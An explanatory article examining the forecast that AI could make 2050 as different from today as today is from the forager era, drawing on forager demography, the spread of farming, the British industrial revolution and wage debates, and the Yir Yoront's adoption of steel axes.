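# The claim that AI will make a world as different from ours as ours is from the hunter-gatherer era

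## The comparison and what it claims

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change human life within a few decades as much as it has changed since the last ice age. They often illustrate this by comparing us with hunter-gatherers, or foragers, who live mainly from wild plants and animals, as all humans did until about 12,000 years ago. A recent version comes from Ajeya Cotra, who has studied the pace and risks of AI since 2018 and led grantmaking on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, Cotra said there was a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will look "as different from today as today does from the hunter-gatherer era". The reasoning is that AI will automate all intellectual work and so fit 10,000 years of progress into 25.

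Most people expect something far milder. In Cotra's account of the mainstream view, the world of 2050 has a slightly larger population, somewhat better medicine, slightly longer lives and a few new technologies. The next 25 years bring roughly as much change as the last 25, which was considerable but manageable. Many people who hold this view also expect very capable AI soon, and think it is what will keep progress going at its usual rate. Cotra gives the more radical change a "pretty good chance" without stating a number, and someone could agree with that while thinking the milder future more likely.

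### Four meanings of "alien"

Someone who calls a world so different from ours "alien" could be making any of four separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A way of life can differ from ours in its material conditions, such as how long people live and what they eat. Among recent foragers, for example, about four in ten children died before the age of 15. A way of life can also be impossible to foresee. Nobody who gathered wild grain could have predicted the pension fund, because it depends on money, wages, written records and courts, none of which existed yet.

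Some ways of life are hard to understand even for people who study them closely. In *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, David Kaplan (2000) quotes the demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa. Howell judged that after more than 25 years of fieldwork among them, anthropologists still had trouble grasping what chronic hunger feels like.

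Finally, a way of life can be hard to live in. In 1948 researchers persuaded nine Aboriginal adults at a mission station in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, to live on wild food for a study. On the fifth day several of the men, tired of the diet, threatened to quit and walked to the nearest settlement to buy flour and rice. They presumably understood the older way of life better than the researchers did, but they had grown used to another.

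Large material change is not necessarily hard to live with. The anthropologist Jon Altman, whom David Kaplan also quotes, noted that present-day foragers in Australia want rifles, motor vehicles and televisions in apparently unlimited quantity. A development that nobody predicted can also make sense to people once it has arrived. Cotra's sentence is about how the world will look, which mainly concerns material conditions. It could be true whether or not the people of 2050 find their own lives strange.

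### Looking back and looking forward

People today can study foragers in some detail. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues interviewed older members of the Ache, a people of eastern Paraguay, about their life in the forest before peaceful contact with outsiders in the 1970s. Four decades later, the Ache could still say who had hunted with whom. Archaeologists can also date hearths and bones, and visitors can learn a forager language with patience.

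No forager could have made an equivalent study of our world. Describing a future invention in working detail is most of the work of inventing it, and later inventions build on earlier ones, so the further off an invention is, the harder it is to describe. A forager at the end of the ice age would have needed to imagine farming before cities, and cities before household electricity.

Anyone who accepts Cotra's comparison should therefore expect to be in roughly that forager's position, able to guess that much will change but not how. The parallel is imperfect, because ice age foragers had no earlier transformation to reason from, whereas we have records of at least one and good evidence of another. Also unlike the foragers, who could not live through twelve thousand years of change, most of the people who will be alive in 2050 are alive now and will see the intermediate steps as they happen.

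In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) plotted economic output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years. The industrial revolution appears as a sharp bend even on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity. They remark that further change of this magnitude "may be difficult to comprehend".

### Forager life in numbers

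Anthropologists have measured the lives of several recent forager peoples, so one side of the comparison can be described with figures. Kelly (2013) insists in *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers* that these peoples do not fit a single type, and averages hide a good deal of the variation among them.

The firmest evidence concerns death. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, gathered the best available records of deaths in groups with little or no access to modern medicine, leaving out estimates from standard demographic tables. On average, 57 of every 100 children in these groups lived to 15.

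| Group | Life expectancy at birth | Of 100 born, alive at 15 | Of 100 born, alive at 45 | Further years expected at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ache (Paraguay) | 37 | 66 | 43 | 21 |
| !Kung (Kalahari) | 36 | 59 | 39 | 20 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 34 | 57 | 40 | 24 |
| Hiwi (Venezuela) | 27 | 53 | 29 | 18 |
| Agta (Philippines) | 21 | 45 | 26 | 14 |
| Sweden, 1751–59 | 34 | 60 | 43 | 20 |

A life expectancy of 35 includes deaths in childhood, which pull the average down. Adults who escaped accident, violence and infection often lived to a fairly old age. Across the premodern groups with good data, the most common age of adult death was about 72, compared with 85 in the United States in 2002.

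Gurven and Kaplan separated these effects with a formula for the risk of death at age x:

h(x) = a₁·exp(−b₁x) + a₂ + a₃·exp(b₃x)

The first term is the risk of dying in early childhood, which starts high and fades quickly. The constant a₂ is a background risk that is the same at every age, and the last term is the risk from ageing, which starts near zero and grows exponentially. With the average forager values (a₁ = 0.422, b₁ = 1.131, a₂ = 0.013), the childhood term alone would leave 69 of 100 children alive at 15. The background risk of 1.3 per cent a year lowers that to 57, and ageing lowers it by less than one more. The ageing risk doubles about every eight years (b₃ = 0.086).

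The same formula implies that about 35 of every 100 forager children died before age five. Today there are roughly 4 such deaths per 100 births. This rate combines the 4.9 million deaths before age five in 2024, from WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), with about 133 million births a year. The births are calculated from INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations estimates, which has 8.3 billion people and 16 births per 1,000 of them. The rate also varies widely between countries, and UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026) lists twenty where it is above 6 per 100. World life expectancy is now 73.8 years, twice that of the longest-lived group of foragers in the table. Sweden in the 1750s had almost the same mortality as the Hadza, so most of the gap between foragers and people today is less than three centuries old.

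Forager groups were small, but their members knew more people than the size of a camp would suggest. About 560 Northern Ache lived in 18 to 20 bands, or around 30 people each. The 950 or so Eastern Hadza whom Hill and colleagues studied lived in 49 bands, or about 19 people each. The researchers picked 1,201 random same-sex pairs of adults and asked one member of each pair whether the other had ever talked, hunted or shared food with them. From the answers they estimated the yearly chance of each kind of contact. These chances were often small, but they add up over the years. A pair with a 5 per cent chance of meeting in any year has a 75 per cent chance of meeting at least once in 27 years, which is about how long two people who enter adulthood together can expect both to be alive.

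On this basis, an Ache man would talk with about 290 other men in his lifetime and a Hadza man with about 427. Including women and children, Hill and colleagues estimate a social world of about a thousand people, as many as in a large secondary school. The greater difference today is how much people depend on others they never meet, in a world of 8.3 billion people.

Working hours are more disputed. In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers the "original affluent society", and in his essay *The Original Affluent Society* he argued that "hunters and gatherers work less than we do". He estimated that adults spent three to five hours a day getting food. His estimate relied on two small studies. One was the Arnhem Land experiment, in which the nine adults from the mission took part for eleven days and had no children to feed. In the other, the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded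 the comings and goings of a single !Kung camp for four weeks in 1964 and found that people spent about 20 hours a week getting food.

David Kaplan objected that these studies counted too little as work. When Lee later added toolmaking, cooking, fetching water and other chores, the total rose to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. Lee replied that people in industrial countries also do housework and shopping on top of a paid job. Kaplan also doubted that the !Kung were affluent. Lee's four-week study ended just as the leanest months began, and Howell described the !Kung as very thin and often hungry throughout the year. A later re-analysis of the 1960s data, *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, rates their nutrition and health as "at best, precarious".

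Better evidence on working hours comes from *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019). It uses 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small-scale societies, collected by researchers who visited people at random moments of the day and noted what they were doing. Counting housework and childcare, men who did no work for the market worked about 45 hours a week, and men who worked only for the market worked about 55. Women worked nearly 55 hours either way. Adding data from 14 industrialised countries gave a similar pattern. Only one of the eight societies, the Efe of central Africa, lived mainly by foraging, and it worked the second least of all the populations. Sahlins seems to have been right that foragers did not toil without rest, but wrong about how much less they worked. The change in hours is small compared with the change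 in child mortality.

Equality and specialisation are harder to express in a single figure. The Ache had no overall leader and never all assembled for a political or religious purpose. They also shared food widely. Hill and colleagues asked Ache and Hadza people about a randomly chosen adult of the same sex. Among the Ache, 87 per cent had received meat from that person, as had 26 per cent of the Hadza over a seven-year period. A city dweller today could hardly say the same of one neighbour in a hundred. David Kaplan points out that foragers have no "jobs" or "occupations" in the modern sense, and nearly every adult helps to get food. He adds that if work meant only getting food directly, most members of an industrial society would do no work.

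All these figures describe people of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and are an uncertain guide to the ice age. Gurven and Kaplan call their data "one lens into our past, however imperfect". Infectious disease and dealings with miners and colonists had disrupted many of the groups before anyone counted them. Many recent foragers also live in deserts and other marginal places, while their ancestors had the whole habitable world. The Ache and Hadza have hostile neighbours and no long-distance trade, so foragers elsewhere may have had wider contacts. Ancient burials give different estimates. One prehistoric series in Gurven and Kaplan's comparison has a life expectancy at birth of only 20, either because lives were shorter or because burials are a distorted sample. Data on recent foragers can still establish the range of lives that people have managed without farming or modern medicine.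 High child mortality occurs in every group in the table, so it very probably held in the ice age too, but the precise length of the working week is much less certain.

### What has not changed

Much of forager life is familiar to a modern reader. Foragers have full human languages. They keep track of relatives by blood and by marriage, and they also create kin through ritual. An Ache adult, for example, has a special name for the person who cut their umbilical cord, and each owes the other support. In the interviews, which asked about pairs of people, 71 per cent of the Ache had joked with the other person and 69 per cent had heard that person sing. About a fifth of both the Ache and the Hadza had received food from the other person when sick or injured.

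Status mattered as well. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, whom David Kaplan cites, has argued that Hadza, !Kung and Ache men take on risky hunts partly to win recognition. Grief must have been more common than it is now. If each child had a 57 per cent chance of reaching 15, and the risks were independent, a couple with four children had about a 90 per cent chance of losing at least one. We can understand these parents' loss even though their material conditions were very different from ours.

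A change as large as the one since the ice age could therefore leave much of human life recognisable. The precedent is limited, though, because humans did all the thinking during those 12,000 years, and Cotra forecasts a period in which they would no longer do all of it.

### Transformative AI and AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, but speakers use the term for very different levels of ability. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel at DealBook, a business conference in New York, where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, but eight then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked how both could be true, panellists switched to a weaker definition, which existing products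 nearly meet. Someone using the weaker definition can consistently expect both AGI soon and a 2050 much like today.

The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effects on society, regardless of its abilities. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found this and rival definitions too vague and proposed three levels. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

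- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI, in their narrower use of the term, changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A rise in productivity across the whole economy would be one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, such as health, income and energy use per person, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

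Karnofsky's definition matches only the radical level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that past changes that large came from clusters of technologies, together with other changes in society, and that no single technology has clearly produced one. They think AI might be an exception because it is more a method for producing many technologies than a single technology.

Cotra's comparison implies more change than any of these definitions requires. Both the agricultural and industrial revolutions separate us from foragers, but AI would count as radically transformative if it matched either one. It could do that and still leave the world of 2050 much more like ours than ours is like the foragers'.

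## How farming and industry changed human life

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural revolution, in which foragers gave way to farmers, and the industrial revolution, in which machines took over much of the work of making things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call these "production revolutions". Today's population is as large and wealthy as it is because of both. Many of the people who lived through them gained little or ended up worse off, and few had much say in what happened.

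### The slow start of farming

People in southwest Asia gathered wild wheat and barley for thousands of years before anyone farmed them. The ear of a wild cereal breaks apart when ripe and scatters its seed. A few plants carry a mutation that holds the grain on the ear, which is a handicap in the wild. But people harvesting a field lose less grain from these plants, so the mutants' share of the harvest is larger than their share of the field. If people sow part of that harvest, the mutants become slightly more common every year.

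Charred grain from early villages shows that domesticated plants took more than a thousand years to replace wild ones, although under strong selection of this kind they could in theory have taken over a field within two centuries. The change was slower perhaps because people often harvested before the grain was ripe or took fresh seed from wild stands. A farmer in the middle of this period would hardly have noticed the crop changing.

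According to the University of Cambridge, farming emerged independently in several parts of the world around 12,500 years ago and became the main way of getting food around 5,000 years ago. That interval is about 300 generations. The shift could also be slow within a single region. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, a paper that reviews the archaeology of the Indian subcontinent, dates the earliest crops there to 8,500 years ago, at Mehrgarh in what is now Pakistan. It reports that farming became the main livelihood in the fertile north only about 4,000 years ago, and later still in the south.

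Farmers from western Anatolia and the Aegean began moving into Europe about 8,600 years ago. In the 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza estimated that farming then advanced across the continent at about a kilometre a year, or 25 kilometres a generation. The advance was uneven, with long halts and sudden jumps. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025), Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues simulated the spread from Anatolia into central Europe and compared the results with DNA from 67 prehistoric people. The simulations matched the DNA best when about 2 per cent of the farmers' moves were very long, averaging 800 kilometres. A forager in one valley might therefore have seen the first farmers arrive within a few years, even though the spread across Europe took millennia.

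### How farmers replaced foragers

Ancient DNA has shown that farming spread through most of Europe because farmers moved in. Archaeologists had long debated whether this was the case or whether local foragers had copied farming from their neighbours. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) estimate that the migration replaced 70 to 100 per cent of local ancestry between 6500 and 4000 BCE (*Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*). Where 80 per cent was replaced, only a fifth of people's ancestry came from the local foragers.

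Such a turnover does not require mass killing, because the farmers were far more numerous. Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that the farmers' effective population, roughly the number of people who pass on their genes, was about five times the foragers', with a probable range of three to seven. If two such populations had merged completely and peacefully, the foragers would have supplied a sixth of the later ancestry, a turnover of 83 per cent.

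Farmers and foragers lived near each other for many generations, and in some places for thousands of years. Tsoupas and colleagues compared six versions of the model. In the best one, the two groups mixed little at first and more over time. They estimate that mixing increased for about 70 generations, although anything from 2 to 136 fits the data. They also infer that competition between the groups was limited. There was violence in the period, though, since archaeologists have found massacre sites and mass graves from a crisis in central Europe's first farming culture about 7,000 years ago.

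Olalde and colleagues studied the DNA of 112 people who lived in and around the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany between 8500 and 1700 BCE. A population with about half forager ancestry survived there some three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. All 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men they could assess carried male lineages typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Women from farming communities had evidently joined forager ones, plausibly bringing knowledge of farming with them. Their descendants grew some crops but continued to hunt and fish until about 3000 BCE, when more intensive farming arrived with the plough. Around the Baltic and in Scandinavia, some communities returned from farming to hunting and fishing.

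These are the clearest cases in prehistoric Europe of people choosing how much of the new way of life to accept. They could choose because their rivers and coasts were rich in wild food and their land was poor for early farming, protections that foragers on the fertile soils further south lacked.

### What farming did to health

Malnutrition and illness in childhood can stunt growth, so archaeologists use adult height as a rough guide to childhood health. Many skeletons of early farmers are short. But height also runs in families, so if Europe's early farmers were mostly newcomers, they may have been short because their ancestors were.

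Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*. They assembled DNA data and height estimates from long bones for 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants linked to height in living Europeans. From the relationship between scores and heights across the whole sample, they predicted each person's height and compared it with the height estimated from the bones.

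Relative to this expectation, the 46 early farmers were on average 3.82 centimetres shorter than the 23 foragers who came before them. Later people regained this height slowly. By the same measure, Copper Age people were 1.95 centimetres taller than the first farmers, Bronze Age people 2.70 and Iron Age people 3.27.

The result is tentative. If farming had made no difference, a gap this large between farmers and foragers would turn up by chance about 4 times in 100. The polygenic score also explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in height, so it left much of the inherited difference uncorrected. When Marciniak and colleagues added a broader measure of ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres, a gap that would turn up by chance about 12 times in 100. They consider this correction too strong, because it partly counts the same genetic effects twice.

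A larger study has since weakened the case. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025) compared thigh bones and DNA from 659 people across western Eurasia. It found that early farmers were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, and attributed at least part of the difference to genes. But *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) measured 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and concluded that farming impaired growth, with a gradual recovery over 6,000 years. According to the review in *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, most studies of populations outside Europe since the 1980s have also found that people became shorter after taking up farming, though a few found no change or a small increase.

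Marks on teeth and skulls add a little evidence. Marciniak and colleagues looked for three signs of childhood illness or poor nutrition, such as bands of thin tooth enamel. Of the 18 early farmers whose skulls were complete enough to check for all three, 14 had at least one. But so did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, by which time average height had largely recovered. Only five foragers could be checked this way, too few for a useful comparison. The marks are also ambiguous. A child must survive an illness for some time before it shows in the bones, so a skeleton without marks may belong to someone who died quickly.

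Farming probably worsened childhood health in many places, though it is uncertain by how much, and in Europe the effect on height may have been small. Early farmers ate a narrower diet than foragers and risked famine when a harvest failed. They also lived in permanent villages, close to their animals and their own waste, where infections spread easily.

### How population grew while health worsened

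A population can grow even when its children become less healthy, as long as parents leave more than enough surviving children to replace themselves. Suppose forager women have a baby every four years for 14 years, an average of 3.5 each. If 57 per cent of children live to 15, as in the forager groups described earlier, two of each woman's children grow up, which is just enough to replace two parents. Now suppose settled life shortens the gap between births to three years, while worse health cuts survival to 50 per cent. Each woman then has an average of 4.7 children, of whom 2.3 grow up, so the population increases by about 17 per cent each generation and more than quadruples in 250 years.

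These numbers are only an illustration, and real long-run growth was much slower. Even an increase of 1 per cent per generation multiplies a population twentyfold in 300 generations.

The archaeological evidence fits this explanation. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* notes that settled living shortens the interval between births. One reason may be that a mother who moves camp often can carry only one small child at a time. Another may be that cereal porridge allows earlier weaning. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that population in the central Mediterranean rose with the arrival of farming while bodies became smaller. It suggests that women's bodies put energy into reproduction instead of growth, and that children's bodies may have spent more energy fighting disease.

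Population growth also made farming hard to abandon, whether or not anyone meant the change to be permanent. Farming can feed many more people than foraging on the same land, so once farmers had filled a region, most of them would have starved if they had all gone back to wild food.

### Work and power after foraging

Sahlins's claim that foragers worked less than we do leaves open whether the first farmers worked more than foragers. Prehistoric working hours leave almost no trace, so anthropologists have studied living people who are taking up farming. Comparisons between peoples are unreliable because they also differ in environment and customs. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) avoided some of this difficulty by comparing communities within a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. Some Agta live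 entirely by hunting and gathering, while others also grow rice.

The researchers lived with the Agta for two years. At regular intervals between 6 am and 6 pm, they recorded what people were doing, covering 359 people in ten communities. Those who mainly foraged worked about 20 hours a week outside camp, and those who mainly farmed worked about 30. Women accounted for most of the difference, because farming took them out of camp and into the fields. In the communities that farmed most, women had half as much leisure as women in communities that only foraged.

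The 20 hours leave out domestic chores, as Lee's first figures for the !Kung did. An average Agta adult spent about 24 hours a week working outside camp and another 20 on chores, nearly the same total as Bhui and colleagues found for men in small-scale societies who did no market work. The researchers also observed people only in daylight, and the communities that took up rice may already have differed from the others. Leisure is also a poor measure of a good life, and the Agta had the shortest lives of the forager groups in Gurven and Kaplan's data.

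Abigail Page, one of the researchers, warned against drawing direct conclusions about prehistory from present-day foragers. But if early farmers did work harder, she said, their switch to farming needs explaining. One likely explanation is that nobody compared the two ways of life as a whole. A family that sowed a patch of wild grain near its camp gained a little food that year. The extra work, infections and dependence on harvests built up over centuries, and mostly affected people who had never lived any other way.

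Farming also allowed some people to gain lasting power over others. A forager can often walk away from a bully, but a farmer who leaves loses a field and a year's food. Stored grain is also easy to count, tax and steal. This change happened slowly, and the first states in southwest Asia formed about six thousand years after farming began there. Kings, landlords and slavery eventually became common in farming societies, and the historian Ian Morris has argued that people's values changed to suit the new arrangements.

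### Engels' pause

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the industrial revolution in Britain between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. Growth in earlier societies had faded, but in Britain it continued and spread to other countries.

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, a young German socialist whose family part-owned a cotton mill in Manchester, published *The Condition of the Working Class in England*. He argued that industrialists were growing rich while most workers remained in misery. In *Engels' pause*, the paper that gave this period its name, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent, or less than 0.2 per cent a year. Wages began to catch up about when Engels's book appeared. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker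 rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

Allen explains both periods with a simple model of the economy. Output Y depends on labour L, capital K (machines and buildings), land T and a level of technology A, which makes each worker more productive:

Y = f(AL, K, T)

The capital stock grows when investment exceeds wear and tear. In Allen's version, unlike the standard one, the saving that pays for investment comes out of profits and rents, because workers had little to save. The new technology required far more machines and buildings than Britain had, and this shortage raised the rate of profit from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists reinvested much of this income. By about 1850 Britain had enough capital to use the technology fully, and from then on wages rose along with output.

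In this account, the inequality helped the economy grow because high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages. A worker who died in 1835 did not live long enough to benefit from that rise.

### The dispute over wages

Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, disputes much of this. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he reworked the calculation with newer data and found that output per worker had risen less than Allen thought. He also set out how much the estimates of real wages differ.

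| Growth in Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein (the figure Allen quotes) | 12% |
| Real wages, with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause in wage growth, and those of Humphries and Weisdorf show barely any. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of these optimistic series to Allen's. Crafts therefore keeps Allen's wage data, but reaches a different conclusion from Allen about who gained.

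His argument depends on which prices are used to adjust wages. Workers care how much bread and rent their wages will buy, while an employer compares wages with the price of what the firm sells. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9 per cent. Wages measured against the cost of living rose by 27.1 per cent, but measured against the prices of everything Britain produced they rose by 39.8 per cent. Labour's share of national income depends on the second measure:

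labour's share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ (output per worker)

Since the wage in this formula grew almost as fast as output per worker, labour's share hardly changed, falling from 61 per cent in 1770 to 59 per cent in 1840. Allen had estimated a fall from 56.5 to 49 per cent. Capital's share rose from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but on Crafts's figures almost all of that increase came out of landowners' share. Foreign customers also gained from British industry, because cotton cloth became so cheap that a given quantity of British exports bought 44 per cent fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

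Crafts's view of labour's share is better supported, since most other estimates, including a later one by Allen, show little or no fall. In his revised account, what workers could buy still grew slowly, but even slow growth was unusual by earlier standards. Between 1770 and 1820 Britain's population grew more than twice as fast as the old economy could have supported without a fall in wages, and Crafts calculates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter.

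Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but the early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Before 1830, steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Steam had its greatest effect between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after the patent. Electricity later spread slowly too. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together still employed only 13.4 per cent of workers.

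### Workers whom the machines replaced

National averages are a poor guide to how people fared in the trades that machines took over. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and plentiful, which at first benefited the handloom weavers who turned it into cloth. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. The power loom then destroyed the trade. By 1830 weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence a week, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers remained. Someone who became a weaver at 15 in 1805, when weaving was among the better-paid manual jobs, would have been earning almost three-quarters less by the age of 40.

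Other people found new work. According to Crafts, the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Displaced weavers did not necessarily get these jobs.

Some workers resisted. In the 1810s the Luddites broke textile machinery, and Parliament made this punishable by death. In the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832, farm labourers attacked the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Most people had no lawful way to influence the change, since even after the electoral reform of 1832 only about one man in five could vote. The enslaved people who grew much of the cotton in the American South had no choice.

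### Deadly cities and slow reform

For many families the worst effect of industrialisation was on health. The government statistician William Farr calculated life expectancy at birth for 1841 as 45 years in largely rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. The figure for England and Wales was about 41. Liverpool, one of the richest ports in the world, had a lower life expectancy than any of the forager groups described earlier except the Agta. Families crowded into cellars and shared houses, sewage got into the drinking water, and infections killed many small children.

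Britain eventually passed laws to deal with the harms of industrial life. The delays below are counted from 1771, when the inventor Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire. Some of the laws applied only to England and Wales.

| Year | Change in the law | Years since 1771 |
|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Parliament repeals its ban on trade unions | 53 |
| 1833 | Most textile mills may no longer employ children under nine, and inspectors enforce the rules | 62 |
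| 1847 | Women and teenagers in textile mills gain a ten-hour day | 76 |
| 1848 | Towns may set up local boards of health | 77 |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns gain the vote | 96 |
| 1870 | Elected boards may build schools where there are too few | 99 |
| 1871 | Trade unions gain secure legal status | 100 |
| 1875 | Local authorities must provide drainage and see to the water supply | 104 |
| 1880 | School becomes compulsory up to the age of ten | 109 |
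| 1918 | Nearly all men and most women over 30 may vote | 147 |

The length of each delay in the table depends on the starting date. Small children worked in the mills from the start, so 62 years is a fair measure of how long they waited for an enforced law. An act of 1802 had limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills, but it provided no professional inspectors and did little. The great urban slums grew up mainly after 1800, so the delay for sanitation was shorter than the table suggests. Parliament first made matters worse for unions by banning them in 1799. The remedies were also modest. The ten-hour day of 1847 still meant a 58-hour working week, not counting housework.

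These laws cannot have ended Engels' pause, because wages began to rise in the 1830s and 1840s, before most workers had votes or secure unions. If Allen is right, the accumulation of capital would have raised wages without the laws. Higher wages let families buy more food, but better health also required sewers and clean water, which economic growth could fund but towns had to decide to build. Death rates in the large cities fell markedly only from about the 1870s, once towns had begun to invest in these works.

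### The difference in speed

Farming took about 100 generations to cross Europe and about 300 to become the main way of life worldwide. A few people at the frontier saw farming replace foraging around them, but almost nobody lived through the whole shift. Most people were born into much the same world as their grandparents and had no reason to think they were part of a transformation.

Industrialisation took about four generations in Britain, far less time than the shift to farming. The economist Robin Hanson expresses this contrast in the time the world economy takes to double. People could see industrialisation happening, and argue and write books about it, but they might not live to see the benefits. On the series that Crafts uses, a worker born in 1770 who reached the age of 80 would have seen average real earnings rise by 49 per cent, but more than two-fifths of that increase came after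 the worker turned 70. The worker's grandchildren might have been the first in the family to vote, and the great-grandchildren the first required by law to go to school.

Cotra forecasts a much larger change within about 25 years, less than half the time between Arkwright's mill and the first factory law with inspectors to enforce it.

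## Peoples who met the modern world within one lifetime

A few people have gone from hunting with spears to riding in cars within weeks, far faster than whole societies moved from foraging to industrial life, because an industrial society already existed nearby. Their experience is the closest we have to a direct test of whether humans can cross the gap in Cotra's comparison. It bears mostly on two of the four senses of "alien", whether a new way of life is hard to understand and whether it is hard to live in.

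Stone tools are a poor guide to how people lived. Journalists and publishers have called many of these peoples "Stone Age", but some of the best-known already depended on crops, either their own or their neighbours'.

| People | How they lived before | Earlier dealings with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Yir Yoront (northern Australia) | Hunting, fishing and gathering | Occasional violence, then a mission three days' walk away from 1915 |
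| Manus lagoon villagers (now Papua New Guinea) | Fishing, and trading fish for crops | Decades of colonial rule |
| Pintupi Nine (western Australia) | Hunting and gathering | None, though relatives had left to live at missions |
| Peoples of lowland South America | Shifting farming, foraging or both | Varied, and often violent |
| Greenland Inuit | Hunting sea mammals and fishing | Danish rule from 1721 |

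### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked on the western side of Australia's Cape York Peninsula between 1933 and 1935, and spent thirteen months in the bush without seeing another white person. His chapter "Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians", in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Human Problems in Technological Change* (1952), describes how steel axes affected Yir Yoront society after missionaries began giving them to people who had always used stone ones.

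The new axe did some jobs better and broke less often, but it made little difference to the work itself. The Yir Yoront used it for much the same tasks as the old one. According to Sharp, they spent any time they saved asleep.

It made more difference to trade. Yir Yoront country has no stone suitable for axe heads, so they came from quarries about 640 kilometres to the south through long chains of trading partners. A Yir Yoront man gave a dozen spears tipped with stingray spines for one axe head, while 240 kilometres further south a single spear could buy one. Partners met in the dry season, when hundreds of people gathered for initiations and other ceremonies. Once a man could get an axe from the mission, he had less reason to keep up a partnership or make the trip, and the gatherings became duller.

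The stone axe had also supported the authority of older men. Only men made and owned axes, but women used them most, because they cut the firewood. A woman had to borrow an axe from her husband, older brother or father, and each loan reminded both of them who ranked higher. The missionaries gave steel axes directly to women, young men and children. A woman called her steel axe "my" axe, which she never said of a stone one. Many older men distrusted the mission and stayed away, so some had to borrow axes from their wives and sons. The women and young men gained independence, though Sharp thought the change also left them insecure.

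Mission staff and cattle ranchers also expected one person to give orders to a group, but the Yir Yoront had no chiefs and ranked people only in pairs. If a white foreman put an Aboriginal man in charge of a gang digging post holes, only those who ranked below him worked, and the rest slept.

Sharp considered the effect on belief the most serious. The Yir Yoront held that, at the beginning of the world, ancestral beings had settled how everything should be. Each of about two dozen clans had its own totems, which were things and activities connected with its ancestors. These beliefs could prevent people from adopting even a very useful invention. The Yir Yoront knew that tribes 70 kilometres to the north had bark canoes, and they had the materials to make their own. But their ancestors had no canoes, so they kept crossing crocodile-infested water clinging to a log.

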